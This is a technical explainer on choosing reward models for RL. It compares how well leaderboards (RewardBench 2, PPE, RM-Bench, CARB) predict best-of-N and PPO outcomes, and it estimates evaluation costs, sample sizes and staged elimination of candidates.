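### Prepared answers are not the policy's answers

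RewardBench 2 has a best-of-4 format, but it doesn't measure a best-of-N lift. Its answers come from 20 different models and some human writers, and exactly one in four is right by design. A developer's candidate pool contains whatever her policy generates, however many of those answers are right.

The kinds of mistake differ too. In the factuality domain, some wrong answers are natural mistakes, while others come from models that Malik and colleagues instructed to make subtle errors. The team found that reward models had more trouble with the natural mistakes, which are the kind a policy makes in RL. In the focus domain, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question. For example, one prompt is about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and its wrong answers discuss the bombings' effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. The top reward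 model scored 98.4% in this domain, but if a policy rarely makes this mistake, the score does little to help choose its reward model.

Liu and colleagues point out that benchmarks often take the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. Suppose reward model P ranks 85% of pairs correctly when different models wrote the two answers, but only 60% when one model wrote both, while reward model Q gets 75% and 70%. On a leaderboard where different models wrote the two answers in 80% of the pairs, P scores 80% and Q scores 74%. But in RL the policy writes all the answers, so Q would probably be the better choice.

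One result from Frick and colleagues fits this argument. They measured how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 language models matched human voters' ranking. This had almost no correlation with how people later rated the policies trained with those reward models, whereas accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor. However, the individual pairs also compared responses from different language models, so this isn't a clean test of the problem.

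The correctness part of PPE comes closest to a developer's own test, because all 32 answers to a prompt come from one model. But its prompts are from public benchmarks, and its answers are from four models released in 2024.

### How well does a leaderboard predict best-of-N?

Despite these differences, a leaderboard can predict best-of-N results well. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the average best-of-16 result on seven public tasks. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality had the highest correlation. The maths score predicted results on the maths and programming tasks especially well, so the domain scores provide information that the overall score does not.

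If both scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.87 means that a reward model scoring half a standard deviation above another on the leaderboard has about a 73% chance of also scoring higher on best-of-16. The leaderboard is therefore useful for cutting a hundred candidates to ten, but less useful for choosing among those ten.

The correlation is also likely to be lower among candidates that a developer would seriously consider, because the 113 reward models covered a wide range of quality. For example, across the 17 that the team also used for PPO, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 is 0.91, but it drops to 0.65 without the three that the team deliberately trained on flipped labels, and the chance in the example above falls to 62%.

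The paper lists those reward models' scores on several leaderboards, so the same calculation is possible for each leaderboard. The table leaves out the three deliberately weak models.

| Leaderboard | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with the result after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
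| PPE, human preference | 0.88 | −0.29 |

All five leaderboards correlate positively with best-of-16 and negatively with PPO. The negative correlations are largely due to the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as was best-of-16's own correlation of −0.54 with PPO. With so few models, the differences between the leaderboards could easily be chance.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe (its training data and settings) in their own set-up. In one example, they used the same data, learning rate and number of epochs to train reward models on two base models. Two reward models trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored about 72 on RewardBench 2, and PPO with them gave policies that averaged about 55. A reward model trained on the policy's own starting model scored lower, at 68.0, but gave a much better policy, which averaged 60.4.

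### Why might the top of a leaderboard mislead?

Among the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used to train policies, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that humans rated lower. With so few models, the correlation could be negative by chance. All nine also had high RewardBench scores, and the less a test's scores vary, the weaker its correlation with anything else tends to be. But a developer who picks her shortlist from the top of a leaderboard is also comparing models with similarly high scores, and the remaining differences may not help her choose among them.

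A harder benchmark might restore some of the lost information. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench and RewardBench using four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 project and the policies trained with them by PPO. The correlation with the policies' performance was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). These p-values match a sample of 12 points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task. Results for the same reward model aren't independent, so the evidence for RM-Bench is weaker than its p-value suggests.

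If a reward model's training data include a benchmark's prompts or answers, the model's leaderboard score will be too high. Frick and colleagues call such contamination "a very real possibility" for PPE, and note that they can collect new votes on new conversations at any time.

The other kind of contamination affects the evidence that the leaderboard predicts policy performance. If its prompts come from the same public tests that researchers later use to evaluate policies, the two sets of results may agree partly because they share prompts. Malik and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for this, including the correctness part of PPE. For RewardBench 2, they used mostly unpublished user prompts and checked them for overlap with 20 common evaluations. That protects the correlations in their paper, but people can still train on the prompts after publication. Neither team estimates how much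 contamination has raised any score.

Developers can also tune a reward model to a benchmark without training on its prompts, by keeping whichever data and settings raise the score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other people's reward models than for their own, which they hadn't tuned to the benchmark. They see this as a possible sign of tuning. The difference could also arise because other people's models are more varied, and because the team's own collection included some deliberately bad models, which would raise the correlation for that collection.

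Comparing two training datasets is more informative. Malik and colleagues say that the creators of the Skywork dataset selected its preference pairs to produce reward models that do very well on existing benchmarks. The table compares one reward model trained on the Skywork data with the average of two trained on the Tulu preference data. All three have the same base model, learning rate and number of epochs.

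| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 78.8 | 59.5 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The Skywork data raised both leaderboard scores but lowered the best-of-16 and PPO results. The PPO comparison favours the Tulu data because the PPO prompts came from the same source as that data. The best-of-16 prompts did not, yet the gap between the two datasets is larger on best-of-16 than on PPO. A developer who relied on either version of RewardBench would have chosen the wrong dataset for these tasks, and would have avoided that mistake by running best-of-16.

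### A leaderboard on the right subject

General leaderboards may also cover the wrong subject. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CARB for 10 cultures and their languages. It covers everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, and each of its 8,576 prompts has one right answer and three wrong ones. They produced the wrong answers by giving language models reference material that didn't match the culture in the prompt. They compared CARB with M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages.

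The two benchmarks can give very different pictures of the same reward model. These scores are for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.

| Model used as a reward model | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 79.9 | 59.9 |
| RRM-7B | 79.9 | 40.9 |

The three are within half a point of one another on the translated general benchmark but more than 30 points apart on cultural questions. Zhang and colleagues blame the poor results of such reasoning reward models on training data made up mainly of maths and programming problems.

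The team then used 20 reward models to pick from 16 answers on three other tests of cultural knowledge and behaviour. The results correlated strongly with the reward models' CARB scores but only weakly with their M-RewardBench scores. The team also used 17 reward models to train policies by RL, with GRPO. CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' performance, while M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10%, and that relationship wasn't statistically significant.

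GPT-4o helped to write the CARB prompts and also graded the open-ended answers on the other tests, so its preferences may have strengthened the agreement. Still, the difference between the benchmarks is large. Since CARB uses prepared answers from 24 models, its advantage can't come from using the policy's own answers. It probably comes from the subject of the prompts, which would help a developer who can find a public benchmark close to her own application.

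### Does matching the prompts and the policy always help?

Wen and colleagues got less clear results with ten reward models trained with different amounts of label noise. They tested whether pairwise accuracy predicts a policy's performance better when the test prompts come from the same category as the prompts used to judge the policy. The categories were chat, hard chat, programming, maths and safety.

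| Average rank correlation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Different categories | 0.52 | 0.38 |

For best-of-N, matching the category improved prediction on average, mostly because of maths. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the maths results, while accuracy on the other categories averaged 0.29. For PPO, matching made almost no difference. The matching category was the best predictor in only two of the five cases, and accuracy on maths prompts was the worst predictor of the maths results, with a correlation of 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO because a single policy learns from all of them.

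They also had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, either by rephrasing them or by replacing them with new prompts from the same category. With PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome weakened steadily as the share grew. Best-of-N was less sensitive to rephrasing. So for PPO, using prompts from the right category didn't clearly improve prediction, but moving away from the exact prompts still made it worse.

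Using the policy's own answers gave no consistent gain either. The team kept the prompts the same and changed which model wrote the answer pairs.

| Source of the answer pairs | Rank correlation with best-of-N outcome | Rank correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B, the policy itself | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
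| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The policy's own answers were the best predictor for PPO and the worst for best-of-N. The stated uncertainties are about 0.03 to 0.05, so their lead over the original answers for PPO is within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues conclude that a developer may not need to sample from the policy to predict well.

The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more than who wrote them. For best-of-N, the most useful pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good answer with a middling one, perhaps because PPO changes the policy more and so depends more on how well the reward model scores good answers. This is a reason to sample several answers per prompt even if their source doesn't matter, because two random answers often won't form the most useful kind of pair.

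These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. The reward models of Wen and colleagues differed only in their randomly flipped labels. Such flips make a reward model worse at everything, so almost any reasonable set of prompts and answers should reveal the damage. A developer's candidates usually have different training data, and one may be good at programming but poor at medical questions. The choice of prompts should then matter much more, as it did for cultural knowledge.

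Experiments by Razin and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues showed that the best reward model can also depend on the policy, so a single public ranking can't be right for every policy. Sampling from the policy doesn't always solve this, since the Llama-based reward models also ranked first in best-of-16.

The case for using one's own prompts is therefore stronger than the case for using one's own policy's answers, at least when the test is pairwise accuracy. But a developer measuring best-of-N lift has little reason to use another model's answers, because she wants to know how much better her own policy's answers could get.

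### Drawing the prompts

The simplest source of evaluation prompts is a random sample of the prompts that the RL run will use. If users' requests differ from those, the developer should sample both and report the results separately, because the policy will learn to exploit the reward model on the training prompts, but users will judge the policy on their own requests.

Raw logs need some cleaning. For the human-preference part of PPE, Frick and colleagues started with 50,000 conversations and removed duplicates, personal information and harmful requests. Malik and colleagues used automatic classifiers to sort prompts by quality and topic, then checked them by hand and reduced the set from about 3,000 to 1,865.

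Each filter changes what the test measures. A developer who removes harmful requests won't learn whether a reward model favours answers that comply with them. If such requests will appear in RL, she should keep them as a separate group. Similarly, if she removes vague or badly written prompts, she won't learn how the reward model scores answers to them, although real users will keep sending such prompts.

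The sample must also stay out of the reward models' training data. Overlap is easy to miss when the developer trains some candidates on her own logs, because a random split of conversations can put near-identical requests in both the training set and the sample. Splitting by user or by date is safer. One advantage of private prompts over any public benchmark is that a downloaded reward model is less likely to have been trained on them.

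### Slices and the weakest category

An average can hide large differences between kinds of prompts. On RM-Bench, the reward model BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 and the chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct have almost the same overall accuracy, 64.9% and 64.8%, but when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, their accuracies are 34.5% and 69.4%. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall (84.1 to 79.5) but lower on maths (77.6 to 89.8).

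Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's weak categories matter more than its average. They took six categories of prompts from the human-preference data: hard, easy, instruction-following, programming, maths and one called "similar". Within each category, they rescaled the reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a generally difficult category wouldn't always count as the weakest. They then summarised each reward model by a quantile of its category scores, trying quantiles from the lowest score to the highest.

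For nearly every measure they tried, lower quantiles predicted the human ratings of the trained policies better. The gain was small (at best a correlation of 0.80, against 0.77 for their evaluations overall) and was based on only nine reward models. This result is a good reason to look at the weakest category, but not to choose a reward model by that category alone.

With only a few candidates, the rescaling is unreliable because a standard deviation calculated from three or four scores is mostly noise. The developer can instead compare the lifts directly, as in this invented example.

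| Slice | Share of prompts | Lift from reward model P | Lift from reward model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Programming | 15% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Medical questions | 5% | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average | | 0.81 | 0.76 |

P has the higher average, but on medical questions the answers it picks are worse than ones chosen at random. RL with P would probably teach the policy to give worse medical answers, and the average would barely reflect this. Most developers would prefer Q or look for a way to fix P before using it.

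A small slice needs more prompts than its share of traffic would provide. In a random sample of 400, a 5% slice has only 20 prompts. If the difference between two reward models' lifts has a standard deviation of 1 per prompt, the 95% interval for that slice is about ±0.44. Dividing the 400 prompts equally among the three slices narrows it to ±0.17. The developer can still calculate the overall lift by weighting each slice by its true share, but the overall interval widens from ±0.10 to ±0.14.

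Using more slices also makes it more likely that one will score low by chance. Suppose a reward model is equally good in six slices, and each measured lift has a standard error of 0.2. On average, its lowest measured lift will be about 0.25 below the true value. It helps to use a few large slices and to define them before seeing any results. Dividing prompts by language is sensible for a product with international users, since Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were weaker and less consistent in languages with less training data.

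A private test can also lose its value through repeated use. If the developer keeps adjusting her reward models until they do well on the same 400 prompts, she is tuning to her benchmark just as others tune to a leaderboard. She can check whether the improvement is real with a second set of prompts that she uses only to compare the finalists.

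## What does the evaluation cost, and how is a budget best spent?

The cost of best-of-N evaluation depends mainly on who marks the answers. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and five candidate reward models, and the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, averaging 500 tokens (about 375 words). The policy then writes 16,000 answers, or 8 million tokens, and the five reward models produce 80,000 scores. The judge gives 16,000 marks if it marks every answer, but at most 5,000 if it marks only each reward model's top-scoring answer to each prompt.

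Sampling and scoring are cheap. For 16,000 answers and five reward models, they take about two GPU-hours, or $6 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Malik and colleagues, who worked mainly on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, report that an average reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about 8 minutes to score RewardBench 2, which has roughly 7,500 answers. At that rate, one reward model should score 16,000 answers of similar length in about 17 minutes, and five should take just under an hour and a half. Sampling takes another 27 minutes, assuming one GPU can generate 5,000 tokens a second when it works on many answers at once.

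### The price of a mark

To mark one answer, a language model might read 1,000 tokens (300 of instructions, 200 of prompt and 500 of answer) and write 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict. The table uses OpenAI's price list from late September 2026 and, for a judge from another model family, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*. The cost for people is based on an assumed $30 an hour and three minutes per answer.

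| Judge | Price per million tokens read / written | 16,000 marks | 5,000 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3.20 | $1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $64 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $160 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $320 | $100 |
| People | | $24,000 | $7,500 |

A judge that reasons at length costs more. If GPT-6 Sol wrote 2,000 tokens per answer instead of 200, the 16,000 marks would cost $352. Evaluation usually isn't urgent, so it can run as batch jobs, which OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists at half the standard rate.

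These prices go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. By late September its successor cost half that or less. The price of human time is unlikely to fall nearly as fast. At the assumed pay, one human mark already costs as much as 375 marks from GPT-6 Sol, so nearly all the ways of saving money described below matter only when people do the marking. With a language model as judge, the developer can usually afford to mark every answer without losing any information.

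### Compared with a leaderboard or with RL

A published leaderboard is free to read. If her candidates aren't on it, she can run RewardBench 2 on all five in about 40 minutes, or two and a half hours if they have 70 billion parameters each.

Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. The table assumes that all the models have about 8 billion parameters and that each policy answers the same 1,000 prompts once after PPO.

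| Method, for five candidates | GPU-hours | Marks needed |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.7 | None |
| Best-of-16 on her own prompts | About 2 | Up to 5,000 for the picks, 16,000 for full pools |
| PPO with every candidate | 3,840 | 5,000 |

PPO needs about 2,000 times as much computing as best-of-16, not counting tuning or repeated runs. At $3 a GPU-hour, the five PPO runs cost about $11,500. That is much more than the cost of any of the language-model judges, but less than half the cost of having people mark all 16,000 answers. A developer who uses human marks for full pools could therefore spend more on the forecast than on the training it was meant to avoid.

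The budget could also go toward better candidate reward models. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took Malik and colleagues 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data, so one PPO run uses as much compute as training twelve more reward models for one pass each. An evaluation that takes little compute makes it practical to try that many training recipes.

Human evaluation after training adds to the cost of the direct method. Frick and colleagues call the whole process "exceedingly expensive" and give cost as the reason for stopping at nine reward models. At three minutes per vote, paid raters would have needed about 610 hours to cast the 12,190 votes. Even that many votes gave only about 190 comparisons per pair of models on average, which is enough to detect a 60 to 40 split reliably but not a closer one. The published ratings are more precise because they also use each model's results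 against all the others.

### How many prompts are enough?

When two reward models pick the same answer to a prompt, the difference between their marks is exactly zero, whatever the judge thinks of the answer. Only the other prompts can separate them. Suppose one reward model's pick is truly better on a share p of those. To detect this at the usual standards, the developer needs

deciding prompts = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

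The 0.98 comes from a significance level of 5%, the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good reward models. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference. When p is close to 0.5, the formula gives roughly 2 divided by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

| True split | Deciding prompts | All prompts, if picks coincide on 40% | All prompts, if picks coincide on 70% |
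|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 4,900 | 8,200 | 16,300 |
| 55 to 45 | 780 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | 320 | 650 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 | 80 | 155 |

If the two reward models picked the same response on 40% of the example's 1,000 prompts, 600 prompts would be left for comparing them. That gives a 69% chance of detecting a 55 to 45 split in the judge's preferences, slightly below the usual standard of 80%.

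Three things can raise the number of prompts needed. First, the judge may give two different picks the same mark, which happens often if it only marks answers right or wrong. If a third of the differing picks tie, the requirement rises from 1,300 prompts to about 1,950. Second, the judge may make mistakes. A judge that is right 80% of the time needs about 2.8 times as many prompts, as calculated in the discussion of judge errors. Third, comparing five reward models creates more chances of a false alarm than comparing two. If the developer compares four challengers with her current reward model and wants a 5% chance of any false alarm, she can test each at 1.25%, which raises the number of deciding prompts from 780 to about 1,110.

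A comparison of average marks instead of wins needs (2.8 × s / d)² prompts, where d is the true difference in lift and s is the standard deviation of the per-prompt difference. With s = 1 and d = 0.1, that is 784 prompts. This total includes the prompts on which the picks coincide, because s is calculated over those too.

Sampling and scoring cost so little that the developer can do both first and count the prompts on which each pair of reward models picks different responses before deciding how many marks to buy. A pilot of 100 judged prompts will give a rough value for s.

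Testing more prompts to separate two nearly equal reward models is seldom worth the money. Chance may explain much of the spread in PPO results among the strong reward models in Malik and colleagues' study, and a best-of-N difference that takes 8,000 prompts to detect would probably be too small to show up in PPO results that noisy. If 1,300 prompts can't separate two reward models, the developer can reasonably choose between them on cost or on how each performs in its weakest category of prompts.

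### More answers or more prompts?

A fixed labelling budget can cover many prompts with few answers each, or fewer prompts with more answers. Wen and colleagues used their reward models with randomly flipped labels to examine which kind of test set made pairwise accuracy a better predictor of the optimised policy's quality.

When the total number of answers in the test set was fixed, using more answers per prompt generally improved the prediction more than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But this comparison ignores labelling effort, and ranking five answers takes more work than choosing between two.

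They then fixed the number of pairwise comparisons that the simulated labellers could make. These labellers made mistakes. When one answer scored 0.5 higher than another on the true standard, a labeller preferred it 73% of the time, and when it scored 1.0 higher, 88% of the time. A sorting algorithm used these preferences to rank the answers to each prompt. For best-of-N, more answers per prompt still helped, but the benefit shrank quickly as the number of answers grew. For PPO, more answers gave no significant advantage.

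Extra answers per prompt can be worth judging because sorting them takes fewer comparisons than there are pairs. Ranking five answers takes about seven comparisons and settles the order of all ten pairs. A budget of 7,000 comparisons therefore covers either 7,000 separate pairs or about 10,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts. But the ten pairs from one prompt share answers, so one wrong verdict can put several pairs in the wrong order. Wen and colleagues don't establish why the benefit is missing for PPO. PPO may depend on how the reward model behaves over a wide range of prompts, in which case covering fewer prompts would cancel out the gain.

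The finding is about accuracy tests, so it applies only indirectly to the lift. If the judge marks only the picks, extra answers need no extra marks, so the labelling budget doesn't limit N. If it marks full pools, 16,000 marks could cover 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each or 250 prompts with 64. The larger pools make each prompt's result less noisy but leave a quarter as many prompts to average over. For N = 16, the 1,000 prompts will usually give a more precise average, unless most of the noise comes from which answers the policy happened to write. They also cover more of what users ask. The larger pools are useful for extending the curve to N = 64.

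### Marking fewer answers

The simplest way to save is to have every reward model pick from the same pools of answers. With five reward models, the policy then has to write 16,000 answers instead of 80,000. The drawback is that any gap in the pools affects the evaluation of all five. If the pools happen to lack a type of answer that one reward model would overrate, the results won't show that flaw.

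If the judge marks only the answers that the reward models pick, it gives at most 5,000 marks instead of 16,000, and usually fewer because several reward models often pick the same answer. If each pair of reward models agrees on 40% of prompts, the five models pick between 2,000 and 3,400 different answers in total. When only two reward models remain, the judge can also skip the prompts on which they agree, which leaves 600 prompts and 1,200 marks. People would need 60 hours to give these marks, compared with 800 hours for all 16,000. A judge that compares the two picks directly makes only 600 comparisons, if it sees each pair in one order.

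With marks for the picks alone, the developer can tell which reward model is better at N = 16, but not how the lift changes with N, because the pool formula requires marks for answers further down the ranking. A reward model that peaks at N = 4 and then declines could look the same as one that is still improving. She also can't calculate the perfect selector's ceiling, the normalised lift that depends on it, or the covariance between scores and marks. Nor can she tell whether the better model's picks beat random answers unless the judge marks some random answers too. One from each pool is enough, which adds 1,000 marks.

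She can still recover part of the curve for two finalists by drawing one random set of four answers and one of eight from each pool and having the judge mark both reward models' picks. This adds at most 4,000 marks and gives unbiased but noisier estimates at N = 4 and N = 8. Marking the full pools at the start also helps if a sixth candidate arrives later, because evaluating it then takes only the 17 minutes of scoring.

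### A cheap judge and a human-checked sample

When the final standard is human opinion, the best use of money is often to let a language model mark all the picks and have people mark a random sample of them, then correct the model's marks with the human ones. How much this saves depends on r, the correlation between the two sets of marks. For a comparison of two reward models, the relevant marks are the differences between their picks. If the language model judges T prompts and people judge n of them, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of human-judged prompts that would be equally precise on their own:

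equivalent human prompts = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/T))

Suppose two finalists differ on 600 prompts and people mark both picks on 200 of them, which takes 20 hours and costs $600 at the assumed rate. With r = 0.5, the results are as informative as human marks on 240 prompts. With r = 0.7 the equivalent is about 300 prompts, and with r = 0.9 about 435. If the language model judges 1,800 prompts instead of 600, the equivalent rises to about 710 at r = 0.9, but only to about 257 at r = 0.5. More marks from the language model therefore add much only if it is a good judge, and a developer with a mediocre judge should spend the money on a better one or on more human marks.

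The correlation is likely to be lower for these differences than for answers in general, because two picks from the same pool have both scored highly with some reward model and tend to be closer in quality than two random answers. A judge validated on easy pairs may therefore save much less human work than expected.

People should mark a random sample of the prompts on which the picks differ. If they marked only the cases where the language model is unsure or where two language models disagree, a correction calculated from their marks would be wrong for the rest. The developer may still want to concentrate on these doubtful cases, because the language model's marks are least reliable there. She can, for example, have people check half of the doubtful cases and a tenth of the others, and give each human mark on the others five times the weight.

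### Dropping weak candidates early

Ruling out a clearly bad reward model takes fewer than 1,300 prompts. The developer can start with a small set, drop the candidates that are far behind, and use the remaining marks to compare those that are still close.

| Stage | New prompts | Reward models left | Marks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| 3 | 800 | 2 | 1,600 |
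| Total | 1,300 | | 3,500 |

Keeping all five to the end would take up to 6,500 marks. Dropping some earlier saves 3,000 marks, which is worth $4,500 with human raters but only $12 with GPT-6 Sol.

A good candidate can be dropped in the first stage through bad luck. If two reward models pick the same response on 40% of 200 prompts, the other 120 decide between them. A reward model that is truly better by 55 to 45 will be behind on those 120 about 12% of the time, so dropping whichever is behind is too harsh. A safer rule is to drop a candidate only if it wins fewer than 40% of the deciding prompts against the leader. The better reward model would then almost never be dropped, an equally good one would be dropped about 1% of the time, and one that truly wins only 35% of deciding prompts would be dropped about 85% of the time. This rule may leave more than three candidates after the first stage,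 which would reduce the saving.

The developer should fix the rule and the stages before she sees any results. If she checks after every 100 prompts and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, she has about a 19% chance over ten checks of declaring a winner between two equal reward models. Testing at the 0.5% level each time keeps that chance below 5%, but real differences then take longer to confirm.

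Early elimination also favours reward models that do well on common prompts. If medical questions make up 5% of traffic, two hundred random prompts contain only about ten of them, so a candidate can be eliminated before anyone learns that it was the only one to handle them safely. If such a category matters, the first stage should include extra prompts from it. It also helps to keep the eliminated candidates' scores on all the pools, because scoring takes little compute and a later problem with the winner may be a reason to reconsider one of them.
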